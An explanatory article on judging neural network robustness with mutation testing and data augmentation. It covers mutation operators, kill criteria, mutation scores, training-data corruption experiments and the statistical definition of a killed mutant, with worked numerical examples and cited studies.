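# Evaluating the robustness of neural networks with mutation testing and data augmentation

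## What mutation testing and augmentation testing measure

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit example data. Anyone relying on the network also needs to know how it behaves when conditions differ from those examples. Mutation testing and augmentation testing both investigate this by deliberately changing something and observing the outputs. Mutation testing makes small changes to the network, or to the process that trains it, and checks whether a given set of test data exposes them. Augmentation testing keeps the network the same and changes its inputs, for instance by blurring or rotating images. Mutation testing comes from 1970s software engineering, while augmentation comes from the training of machine-learning models. Most research on either method uses image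 classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The usual way to grade a classifier is to run the trained network on labelled examples held back from training and count the correct answers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract: if the held-out examples are a random draw from the same source as the training data, the score is a guide to average performance on future data from that source. The score is not a guide to performance on data from other sources.

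Many different settings of a network's weights reach the same held-out accuracy, and a training procedure that selects only for accuracy picks among them arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They retrained production-grade networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying details as minor as the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. Held-out accuracy barely changed, but the retrained copies performed differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour.

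Separately built models can also have the same accuracy but differ in robustness. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 133 combinations of image alteration and strength. On clean images, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both answered 88.4% of the questions in one benchmark correctly. Under the alteration that hurt each model most, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell by 26.3 percentage points and Molmo2-8B's by 33.9. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), tests on another benchmark, with 14 kinds of corruption, showed only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness.

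Some drops in accuracy are much larger. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports that a bird classifier's accuracy fell from 75.13% on clean photographs to 20% under the strongest motion blur and 9% under the strongest Gaussian noise (random speckle). A tester also can't judge by eye how much a change to an image will reduce accuracy. In the experiments of Saxena and colleagues, severely darkening the image lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur" that a person might hardly notice lowered it by 8.1.

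Robustness is how far a model keeps giving correct outputs when something specified changes. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, argue that assessing robustness in practice requires specifying both the range of changes and the loss of performance that the application tolerates, a loss that is smaller for clinical decision support than for a spam filter. They treat good accuracy on unchanged data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

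Their definition covers only changes to inputs. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, report a wider definition, in which the disturbance can be in any component of a machine-learning system, including its data and its learning program. Mutation testing counts as a robustness test only under the wider definition. However, Wang and colleagues point out that some standards use "fault tolerance" for internal faults and "robustness" only for external disturbances.

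### Mutation testing in ordinary software

Take a one-line program that returns the larger of two numbers:

`return a if a > b else b`

Replacing ">" with "<" makes the line return the smaller number. The altered copy of the program is a mutant, and the rule "replace > with <" is a mutation operator. If the programmer has written only one test, which inputs 4 and 4 and expects 4, both the original and the mutant pass, so the mutant survives. If the programmer adds a test with 3 and 5, the original returns 5 and the mutant returns 3, so the new test kills the mutant. The mutant's survival under the first test revealed a gap in the tests, even though the program was correct.

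Some mutants survive for a different reason. Replace ">" with ">=" and the program changes only when the two numbers are equal, in which case it returns a instead of b, the same number. No test can kill this copy, because it behaves exactly like the original. Testers call it an equivalent mutant. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, explain that no automatic method can find all such mutants, since no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing. Sorting them out usually takes human effort. They define the mutation score of a test set so as to leave equivalent mutants out:

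mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If a test set kills 6 mutants out of 10, and 2 of the 10 are equivalent, its score is 6/8, or 75%. A score of 100% means the tests detect every fault the mutants represent, but a programmer might make many others.

The argument that the mutation score matters rests on two hypotheses from 1978. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so real faults should resemble small edits. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults should also catch most complicated ones. Jia and Harman cite some evidence for the coupling effect from experiments on a few small programs, in which tests built to kill single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. It is unclear whether either hypothesis holds for neural networks, because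 their weights are learned in training rather than written by programmers.

### From code to weights

Mutation testing was first applied to neural networks in 2018, with the tools MuNN and DeepMutation, according to the history in *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026). A network has little hand-written logic to mutate because its behaviour lies in its structure and weights. The training script is ordinary code, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) observe in *DeepMutation* that even a slight edit to it often makes the script crash or the training go visibly wrong, and such mutants are too easy to detect to be useful. They therefore designed operators for networks. Pre-training operators alter the training data or program and then train a new network, while post-training operators alter a trained network directly, for example by adding noise to its weights.

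The idea of killing a mutant applies to neural networks with one adjustment. Even a good classifier gets some images wrong, so Ma and colleagues first exclude the test inputs that the original model misclassifies. Any remaining input kills a mutant if the mutant misclassifies it. Mutants are therefore easy to kill with a large test set, since one error among thousands of images is enough, and the proportion of mutants killed no longer distinguishes good test sets from poor ones. Mutation scores for neural networks are designed to correct for this.

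Some inputs are far more likely than others to expose a mutant. A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. An input with a small margin lies near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and a slight change to the weights can move the boundary past it. Ma and colleagues designed their measures to favour test data in this sensitive region. A test set of only easy, typical images may yield high accuracy but still fail to expose many mutants.

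### Augmentation as a training aid and as a test

Data augmentation began as a way to get more out of a limited training set. Engineers add altered copies of the training examples, or blends of several examples, so that the network trains on more varied data and is less likely to overfit, or fit quirks of the training examples. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (2025) lists scarce data and imbalanced classes among the problems that augmentation eases. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) augmented their data modestly, rotating the training images at random by up to 10 degrees and leaving the test images unchanged.

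Augmentation testing alters the test images after training, while the network's weights stay fixed. Using augmentation in training can make these tests less informative. If a network was trained on rotated images, a good score on rotated images shows that it learned to handle rotation, but may show little about how it handles fog. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with training sets scraped from the web. These already contain many blurred images and compression artefacts, so high scores on ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted photographs, no longer show whether a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions or was trained on similar ones. The paper introduces six new kinds of distortion to address this. They were hard for current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers, so it would be wrong to treat fragility as a permanent trait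 of neural networks.

Every test needs an expected answer, and augmentation has an advantage here because it draws on a technique called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs whose output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that computes the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. Given points c and a, the program returns a distance of 34. A person would struggle to confirm that in a large network, but the distance from a to c must be the same, so the tester runs the program again with the points swapped. A different result proves that the program has a bug, even if the tester never learns the true distance. Matching results are weaker evidence, because both runs could be wrong in the same way. The rule that links the two runs is called a metamorphic relation.

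For a classifier, the metamorphic relation comes from a label-preserving transformation, which changes an input without changing its correct answer. A slightly blurred photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so one human label serves for the original and all its altered copies. *TestifAI* (2026) treats image perturbations as metamorphic relations and scores a model by the share of inputs that it still classifies correctly. Without labels, a tester can check only whether the model gives the same answer for the original and the altered copy, so a model that misclassifies both in the same way will pass.

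Augmentation testing depends on the transformation preserving the label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a test that still expects "6" would mark a correct answer as wrong. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for systems that find pictures similar to a query picture. It says that if an alteration destroys the query's category, the tester cannot attribute the failure to the model, and that if the alteration is too weak to change anything, the test is trivial.

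Saxena and colleagues use the simplest summary of the results, the drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh also give a ratio, altered accuracy divided by clean accuracy, where 1 means no loss. For the bird classifier under the strongest noise, the drop is about 66 points and the ratio is about 0.12. The two measures can rank models differently. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 80% has the same drop as one that falls from 30% to 20%, but their ratios are 0.89 and 0.67.

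### Changing the model, the inputs or both

Both methods fit in one table, where the rows give the state of the model and the columns give the state of the inputs.

| | Original inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Ordinary test accuracy, the baseline for both methods | Augmentation testing |
| **Mutated model** | Mutation testing | Filled only by a crossed design |

Augmentation testing compares the original model's results on original and altered inputs. Mutation testing compares the results of the original model and its mutants on original inputs. Running the two methods separately leaves the mutants untested on altered inputs. A crossed design includes this case by running the original model and its mutants on both kinds of input.

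A numerical example shows how the bottom-right cell could matter. A hypothetical classifier reduces each picture to two numbers, x and y. Its score for "cat" is w times x, where the weight w is 1, and its score for "dog" is y. A picture of a cat has x = 2 and y = 1, so "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 1, a margin of 1.

- Blur the picture so that x = 1.3 and y = 1.2. "Cat" still wins, by 1.3 to 1.2.
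- Restore the picture and mutate the weight to 0.8. "Cat" wins by 1.6 to 1, and the mutant survives.
- Apply the mutation and the blur together. "Cat" now scores 1.04 and "dog" 1.2, and the classifier gets the picture wrong.

The blur removed most of the margin, and a mutation that had been harmless removed the rest. This example does not show how often such failures occur in real networks, which have many layers and millions of weights or more, or that the failures are informative. A slightly stronger blur would have pushed the unmutated classifier over the boundary too, so experiments must show that the extra failures from a crossed design reveal something a harsher augmentation test would have missed.

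### Scores, bounds and proofs

By default, each cell of the table holds a measured score, which is the share of tested cases that had a given outcome. If the changes are drawn at random from a specified distribution, testers can also compute a statistical bound, which is an upper limit on the failure rate over the whole distribution at a chosen confidence level. A formal proof covers every change in a specified set, including those nobody tested.

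Suppose a tester rotates a photograph of a car by 1,000 random angles within 5 degrees either way, and the network classifies it as a car every time. The measured score is 100%. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of angles in that range cause an error. A proof would show that none do. Wang and colleagues use this kind of rotation to illustrate local robustness, the property that most proofs about networks address. A network is usually called locally robust for an input x and a size ε if it assigns the same class to x and to every input within distance ε of x, even if that class is wrong.

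Even a proof of robustness for one network can be a poor guide to what can be proved about another trained the same way. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, differing only in their random seeds. Accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. For each network, they then took 100 test images and tried to prove that no change of up to 0.007 in any input value could alter the network's answer. They succeeded for an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. An image counted only if the software completed the proof within five minutes, so the remaining images were not necessarily fragile.

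## Deciding whether the model, the test data or the training process is being judged

Suppose an engineer makes 50 mutants of an image classifier by adding a little noise to its weights, then runs 200 test images through each mutant. If 45 of the mutants misclassify at least one image that the original classified correctly, the test set has killed 90% of them. For ordinary software that would be a good result, because it would mean that the tests detect small faults. Here it also reflects badly on the classifier's robustness, because 45 of the 50 small changes were enough to cause an error. Programmers rarely face this ambiguity because they don't expect a program to keep working after someone replaces ">" with "<", whereas people do expect a network to keep working after slight changes to its weights, such as rounding them to save memory.

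One score cannot separate the two readings, but several scores can. Here are hypothetical results for two networks and two test sets:

| Mutants killed | Test set P | Test set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants of network A | 90% | 40% |
| Mutants of network B | 30% | 10% |

P kills more mutants than Q with either network, so P is the more sensitive test set. Both test sets kill more of A's mutants than of B's, so small changes seem to alter A's behaviour more easily.

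Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, use a measure that makes the comparison between test sets exact. They take a full test set as the strong one, and build a weak one by keeping only the inputs about which the network is highly confident. Both sets then face the same mutants:

sensitivity = (strong set's score − weak set's score) ÷ strong set's score

If P were the strong set and Q the weak one, the sensitivity of network A's mutants would be 50/90, or 0.56. If both sets kill mutants equally often, those mutants have a sensitivity of 0 and don't help distinguish good test data from poor.

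Comparing networks is harder, because the same mutation operator can do very different amounts of damage each time it is applied. Kim and colleagues twice applied an operator that inverts the activations of some neurons to the same digit classifier, and the two mutants differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points. When they applied it once to each of two classifiers trained with the same code and data, the gap was 63 points. A handful of mutants per network is therefore weak evidence of which network is more robust.

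Mutation tools can also discard evidence that a network is fragile. DeepMutation++, the 2019 successor to Ma and colleagues' DeepMutation, discards mutants whose accuracy falls below 90% of the original's, along with any that too many inputs kill. This makes sense for grading test data, since even a poor test set would kill such mutants, but it is a mistake for grading a network. If half of the changes made a network's accuracy collapse, the filter would remove those mutants, and the network might look as robust as one that the same changes barely affected.

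### What counts as the program

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that researchers brought mutation testing into machine learning without settling what the program is and what the tests are. They suggest that training a network resembles test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. In this analogy, the training data are the tests, because each example pairs an input with a required output. The training algorithm is the programmer, which starts with a model that fails most of the tests and adjusts it until enough of them pass.

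In the next round, the held-out test data serve as the tests. If the trained model does badly on them, the data scientist replaces it with a different model and tries again. So there are two programs and two sets of tests, and an experimenter has to say which pair they are using.

Classical mutation testing changes the production code, the program people will run, and leaves the tests alone. When the held-out data are the tests, the production code is the trained model. Post-training operators change the trained model, and Panichella and Liem consider them the only operators that clearly fit the classical pattern.

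Operators that alter training data do not fit this analogy, which treats training examples as tests. For example, an operator that mislabels some training examples changes the tests, and the training algorithm then produces a new program to match. The experimenter checks whether the model trained on correct labels predicts better than the one trained on the wrong labels. Panichella and Liem call this test amplification, a term for deriving new tests from existing ones. Operators that edit the training script are ambiguous in their view, because the script may be production code or only a specification from which the training routine, usually hidden inside a software framework, produces the real program.

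How much of this a reader accepts depends on whether they compare training data to tests or to source code. Training data specify required outputs, as tests do, but they also determine what the finished model does, as source code does. Ma and colleagues treated training data like source code when they designed operators for them. They reasoned that faults in a network can originate in its data, so artificial faults belong there too, and the held-out data can serve as the tests. Either description works if the experimenter uses it consistently. Under both, wrong training labels produce a mutant that gives information about training on bad labels, while adding noise to the weights tests one finished network.

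### Two hypotheses that transfer poorly

Panichella and Liem also doubt that the two hypotheses behind mutation testing carry over to machine learning. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, but the "programmer" of a trained model is an optimisation routine, which does not make the mistakes that many mutation operators imitate, such as duplicating a layer between training steps. People do make mistakes when assembling data, but the damaging ones are often not small edits. A dataset collected in a biased way can lead to discriminatory decisions even though no single example in it looks wrong.

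It is also unclear what "nearly right" would mean for a model. A program should pass all its tests, but a model that fits 100% of its training data has probably overfitted, and even perfect accuracy on held-out data would not guarantee that it behaves as people intend.

The coupling effect links simple faults to complicated ones, so applying it requires a way to tell them apart, and there is no obvious way to do this for neural networks. Retraining a network on the same data, without any mutation, can change many of its weights. Silencing a single neuron may have a large effect or almost none, depending on the neuron.

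Experiments can still check whether the inputs that kill mutants also expose real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, did this for 86 real faults with known fixes. They mutated the fixed versions and computed a coupling strength between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every input that kills the mutant exposes the real fault at least as reliably. Most pre-training operators had a median above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. The best post-training operator reached about 0.5. Coupling therefore exists in networks but is partial, and it is weaker for the post-training operators, which fit the classical pattern best.

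### Grading test data with unrealistic mutants

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) accept in *TEASMA* that post-training mutants may not resemble real faults, but ask whether this matters. If test sets that kill more mutants also find more faults, the mutation score is useful even without that resemblance. Speed is a strong practical reason to use post-training mutants. In their trial on a small digit classifier, mutation analysis took under 49 minutes with post-training operators and over 123 hours with pre-training ones.

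The researchers used eight combinations of network and image collection, drawn from seven networks and six collections that ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. They ran each network on its own training images and used a clustering program to group the images it got wrong that had similar visual features. They counted each group as one fault, because similar images probably fail for the same reason. Counting wrong answers directly would be misleading, since a hundred errors might all come from one fault. Each network had between 191 and 3,118 faults. A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that group, and its fault detection rate is the share of groups it detects.

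Next they drew many random samples of training images, varying the sample size, and compared each sample's mutation score with its fault detection rate. They tried three scoring methods, which can give very different scores. For example, suppose a digit classifier has two mutants and correctly classifies four images showing 3, 5, 3 and 7. One mutant misclassifies the first two images, and the other misclassifies all four.

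- If one error is enough to kill a mutant, both mutants die and the score is 1.
- Ma and colleagues' score counts the classes in which each mutant makes an error. That is two classes for one mutant (3 and 5) and three for the other (3, 5 and 7). Out of 20 possible pairs of mutant and digit class, five count as killed, so the score is 0.25.
- The last method takes the share of mutants that each image kills and averages it over the images. The first two images kill both mutants and the other two kill one each, so the score is 0.75.

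Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. Across the eight combinations, the class-based score's correlation with fault detection was 0.98 or higher. The correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.92 for the score that needs only one error per mutant, and was below 0.1 in all eight for the averaged score.

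The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the samples varied in size. A larger sample kills more mutants and contains images from more groups, so the two numbers would tend to rise together even if the mutants were unrelated to the faults. Other results from the same experiment support this suspicion. Three coverage measures, which grade how varied a set of images is, also had correlations of about 0.99 or higher, and one of them does not use the network at all. The averaged score, which does not grow with the sample, had almost no correlation. A stricter test would compare samples of equal size.

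Their next experiment is more convincing. For each network, they fitted a curve linking the class-based score to the fault detection rate on samples of training images, then used it to predict the detection rate on samples of test images. The typical error averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.17 and 0.18 for the two best coverage measures. Since those measures also grow with sample size, the mutants probably carry some information beyond sample size. Testers can also apply the method to unlabelled test images, because it only compares each mutant's answer with the original network's.

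The relationship between mutation score and detection rate varied a lot from network to network. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a detection rate of about 0.8 for a network that classifies clothing, but only about 0.2 for one that reads house numbers. A rule such as "80% is good enough" would therefore be meaningless across networks.

This partly answers the complaint about realism. Post-training mutants can help grade test data if the tester calibrates the score for each network. It does not show that the coupling effect holds, because the faults in these experiments are groups of similar errors that nobody traced to mistakes in data or code. The method also assumes that training and test images come from similar sources. A test set with a high score may be good at finding errors on ordinary photographs but contain no images that would reveal a weakness to fog or blur.

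### Scoring the network at one input

The other reading, in which killed mutants count against the network, also has a measure. DeepMutation++'s *Robustness Analysis*, a page by the tool's developers, defines a killing score for a single input:

killing score = mutants whose output differs from the original's ÷ all mutants

If 60 of 200 mutants classify an input differently from the original network, the input's killing score is 0.3. The developers treat a high score as a sign that the network is vulnerable at that input, so fewer kills are better here. The score is calculated by comparing each mutant's output with the original network's, without using the correct label. An input that the original and all its mutants misclassify in the same way therefore scores 0, which would suggest perfect robustness.

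To check the measure, the developers made 200 mutants of each of two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then attacked the original networks by repeatedly nudging an input in the direction that most increases the error, and counted the steps until the attack succeeded. For one of the networks, the attack took an average of 1.18 steps on the 100 reviews with the highest killing scores and 16.38 on the 100 with the lowest. They found a similar relationship for individual segments of a review, which they scored by altering the network's internal state as it processed each segment.

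Changes to the weights and changes to the input exposed the same weak spots, at least in this test. The margin is a likely explanation, since a small margin makes the answer easy to reverse with either kind of change. A tester can read the margin from a single run of the original network, while the killing score took 200 runs of mutants. The killing score would have to predict failures better than the margin does to justify the extra computation.

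The killing score is also the clearest case of a number that can be read in two opposite ways. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried averaging it over a test set, a measure they took from the builders of DeepCrime, another mutation tool. A higher average is supposed to be better when it grades the test data and worse when it describes the network. The near-zero correlations count against using the average to grade test data, but they do not show that it is a sound description of the network.

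### Damaging the training data

In 2024, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and Merayo, in *Testing the Robustness of Machine Learning Models Through Mutations*, applied mutations to a different object. They had data on hourly traffic on the Paseo de la Castellana, a main road in Madrid, and models that forecast the flow 12 hours ahead. They wanted to know how much the forecasts would suffer if people had made mistakes when entering the training data, and imitated four kinds of mistake:

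- a missing or misplaced decimal point, so that 18.27 becomes 1.827, 182.7 or 1827
- a missing value that someone has filled with 0, the previous value or the average of earlier values
- a wrong sign
- a wrong digit in the whole-number part

They placed equal numbers of each at random in the 847,152 cells of predictor data. They tested 500, 5,000 and 20,000 errors, or 0.059%, 0.59% and 2.36% of the cells. To save time, they approximated the largest number by putting 2,000 errors into a tenth of the data. About one mutation in ten had no effect, for example when a 0 replaced a 0.

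They trained five kinds of model on the clean and the damaged data. Two were linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The other three were neural networks for sequences: an LSTM; a BiLSTM, which reads the sequence in both directions; and a CNN-BiLSTM, which adds layers that pick out local patterns. For each model, they reported the percentage change in the forecasts' mean absolute error and mean squared error, the second of which gives large errors more weight.

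The random forest was the most robust. Its errors did not change noticeably at the two lower doses, and at the highest dose the absolute error rose by 2.0% and the squared error by 3.8%. Linear regression hardly changed with 500 errors, but with 5,000 its absolute error rose by 4.3% and its squared error by 5.0%, and both figures nearly tripled with 20,000. The LSTM was the least robust and got noticeably worse even at the lowest dose. The BiLSTM and CNN-BiLSTM fell in between, with the CNN-BiLSTM slightly more robust.

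These figures describe training procedures. Each one compares two models from the same procedure, one trained on clean data and one on damaged data, using the same undamaged test data. A small difference between them means that the procedure can learn from slightly faulty records and still produce a good forecaster. It does not show how the finished forecaster would respond to a sensor reading with a misplaced decimal point, which would require altering the test inputs. The figures also do not measure the quality of the test data. Méndez and colleagues say that their method is inspired by mutation testing but is not a direct application of it.

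The ranking is also less certain than it looks. The BiLSTM did better with 5,000 errors than with 500, which Méndez and colleagues attribute to overfitting and randomness. They ran ten experiments per model at the lowest dose and four at each of the others. A useful control would be to train each network several times on clean data with different random seeds and measure how much the error varies. Percentage changes also favour models that were poor to begin with. Linear regression forecast this traffic badly even from clean data, so its stability at the lowest dose is only weak evidence in its favour.

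### Writing down what a score means

Most of this confusion is avoidable if testers fix the meaning of a score before they compute it. Panichella and Liem ask researchers to state what the production code is, what the test code is and which system is under test. For an evaluation of robustness, a short written record can cover this in four steps:

1. Name the object judged. A practical way to find it is to ask what someone would replace or repair if the score came out badly: the test set, the trained network or the training procedure.
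2. Describe the change: which operator or image alteration, how strong, how many times, and whether training happens before or after it. D-Score, a 2023 method that combines mutants and altered images in one score, needs an entry for each kind of change.
3. List what stays fixed and what the score will be compared with. To compare two test sets, use the same mutants for both. To compare two networks, use the same test data, operators and strengths, and keep the mutants that fail badly.
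4. State which direction is good, and for which object.

The designs covered so far would have these entries:

| Object judged | Change applied | Comparison | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Edits to one trained network | Different test sets, same mutants | High mutation score |
| Trained network | The same edits to each network | Different networks, same test data | Few changed answers |
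| Trained network at one input | Edits to that network | Different inputs, same mutants | Low killing score |
| Trained network | Altered test inputs | Original and altered inputs, same network | Small drop in accuracy |
| Training procedure | Errors in the training data, then retraining | Models from clean and damaged data, same clean test data | Small rise in error |

In the example with 45 killed mutants out of 50, the mutants are copies of one trained classifier with noise added to their weights and no retraining. To grade the 200 test images, an engineer could run another 200 images on the same 50 mutants and count the set that kills more as better. To grade the classifier, the engineer would need a second classifier with 50 mutants made in the same way, and would run the original 200 images on them and count the classifier with fewer killed mutants as better.

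## Making mutants and deciding when one is killed

Running two test sets on the same 50 mutants is a fair way to compare them, but the result depends on how the mutants were made and what counts as a kill. Three tools introduced most of the options. MuNN (2018) alters trained networks, DeepCrime (2021) alters the training data or the training program, and DeepMutation (2018) can do either.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function, which might, for example, turn negative sums into zero. Training goes through the data many times in small batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

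### Operators that act before training

Ma and colleagues based DeepMutation's pre-training operators on mistakes people could make while collecting data or writing a training script. According to Ahmed and colleagues, DeepCrime's operators come from three studies of real faults. The table lists all eight of DeepMutation's pre-training operators and the DeepCrime operators that are easiest to match to a mistake.

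| What the operator changes | Fault it imitates | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gives some training examples the wrong label | Labelling mistakes | Both |
| Deletes some training examples | Accidental deletion | Both |
| Adds noise to training inputs | Poor recordings, such as photographs taken in rain or dust | Both |
| Duplicates some training examples | Collecting the same item from two sources | DeepMutation |
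| Shuffles the training examples | Overlooking that their order can affect training | DeepMutation |
| Removes a layer | Deleting a line of code | DeepMutation |
| Adds a layer | Adding or duplicating a line of code | DeepMutation |
| Removes a layer's activation function | Forgetting to include it | Both |
| Replaces the activation function, the loss function or the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) | Choosing the wrong one | DeepCrime |
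| Changes the batch size, the number of passes through the data or the learning rate (the size of each training step) | Choosing a poor value | DeepCrime |

*Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) lists 24 DeepCrime operators, of which five change the data and 19 change the program. Those missing from the table include operators that make the classes unequal in size, make them overlap, remove biases or change the starting weights. Another alters dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

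Most operators have settings. For example, an operator that deletes training data can delete 10% or 20% of it, and each setting produces a different mutant.

### Operators that act on a trained network

DeepMutation also has eight post-training operators:

| Operator | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Moves selected weights by random amounts, usually small |
| Weight shuffling | Rearranges the weights on a neuron's incoming connections |
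| Neuron effect blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so that it influences nothing |
| Neuron activation inverse | Flips the sign of a neuron's sum before the activation function |
| Neuron switch | Exchanges two neurons in the same layer |
| Layer deactivation | Cancels the effect of a whole layer |
| Layer addition | Inserts a layer or a copy of one |
| Activation function removal | Cancels a layer's activation function |

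The last three have counterparts among coding mistakes, but shuffling a trained neuron's weights does not resemble a mistake a programmer would make. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and say they meant their operators to measure the quality of test data rather than to copy human errors. MuNN has five similar operators, and Kim and colleagues give deleting neurons and changing weights as examples.

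### Counting kills by class

Because a large test set kills almost every mutant, Ma and colleagues count classes instead of dead mutants. A test set kills a class of a mutant if the mutant gets wrong at least one image of that class that the original network got right. The score is then

mutation score = classes killed, added up over all mutants ÷ (number of mutants × number of classes)

Take a hypothetical classifier with three classes and four mutants, and suppose two test sets kill these numbers of classes:

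| | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 | Mutant 4 | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied test set | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Easy test set | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

Trivial and equivalent mutants bring the scores of different test sets closer together. Suppose mutant 3 is equivalent and mutant 4 is trivial, meaning so badly damaged that any test set kills all its classes. Every test set then scores at most 9/12 because of mutant 3 and at least 3/12 because of mutant 4. Without those two mutants, the varied set scores 3/6 and the easy set 1/6, so the gap between them doubles from 0.17 to 0.33.

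Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity, the relative drop in score from a strong test set to a weak one, for the operators of DeepMutation++. On a digit classifier, mutants made by Gaussian fuzzing had a sensitivity of about 97%, but those made by weight shuffling had only 0.3%, because both test sets killed them almost equally often. The layer-removal operator had the opposite problem because it produced equivalent mutants. The only layers it could remove from this classifier were dropout layers, which do nothing after training.

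Ma and colleagues tried to exclude trivial mutants by discarding any that misclassified more than 20% of the test images that the original network got right. This filter cannot remove equivalent mutants. It also uses the test set under evaluation to choose the mutants, so two test sets may be evaluated on different mutants. Kim and colleagues add that such thresholds are hard to set by hand, since a poor choice can leave no mutants or only equivalent ones.

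To check their mutation score, Ma and colleagues drew pairs of equally large samples from two image collections. One sample in each pair covered all ten classes evenly, and the other drew about 80% of its images from a single class. The even sample always had the higher score. This is unsurprising, because the score counts the classes on which each mutant is killed, and the lopsided sample had few images from the other nine. The mutants' average error rate is better evidence because it does not count classes, and it was also higher on the even sample every time. For example, one group of mutants misclassified 17.2% of an even sample and 13.4% of a lopsided one.

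### Why one training run is not enough

Training involves chance because the weights start at random values, the examples arrive in random order, and some calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run. Two networks trained with the same code and data therefore end up with different weights and disagree on some inputs.

Kim and colleagues trained a digit classifier 20 times and applied the layer-removal operator, which had no effect on it, to each copy. On 0.99% of the 60,000 training images, or about 600, some copies were right and others wrong. If a tester compared two of these copies and counted any new error as a kill, some images would count as killing a network that the operator had not changed. A pre-training mutant needs its own training run, so a single comparison cannot separate the effect of the mutation from the effect of retraining.

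Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella proposed a statistical definition in 2020, which DeepCrime adopted. A mutant is no longer one network but a whole group trained from the same mutated source. To decide whether a test set kills it, DeepCrime follows these steps:

1. Train the original 20 times and the mutant 20 times.
2. Measure the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set.
3. Declare a kill if the two groups of accuracies differ with a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5.

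The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect. The effect size is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. Suppose the originals average 99.0%, the mutants average 98.8%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The effect size is 1 and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the test set kills the mutant. If the mutants averaged 98.92%, the effect size would be 0.4 and the mutant would survive whatever the p-value.

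This definition also works for networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle, because it needs only a measure of performance. However, it applies to the test set as a whole and does not show which inputs exposed the mutant.

DeepCrime computes a separate score for each operator:

mutation score = settings killed by both the test data and the training data ÷ settings killed by the training data

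Kim and colleagues give an example with the operator that adds noise to training data. Suppose the training data kill every mutant with noise in at least 30% of its training examples, and the test data kill only those with noise in at least 50%. The score is then (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. The training data serve as the reference because a network usually performs best on them, so a mutant they do not kill is probably equivalent to the original network. This removes most equivalent mutants from the score without manual inspection.

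### From a verdict to a probability

The result of the statistical test still depends on which 20 copies the tester trained. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) measured this dependence in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 200 unmutated digit classifiers and 200 mutants at each of five settings of the operator that deletes training data. They repeatedly drew 20 unmutated networks and 20 mutants and applied DeepCrime's test. As a control, they compared unmutated networks with other unmutated networks.

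| Training data deleted | None | 3.12% | 9.29% | 12.38% | 18.57% | 30.93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that ended in a kill | 6% | 13% | 45% | 47% | 85% | 100% |

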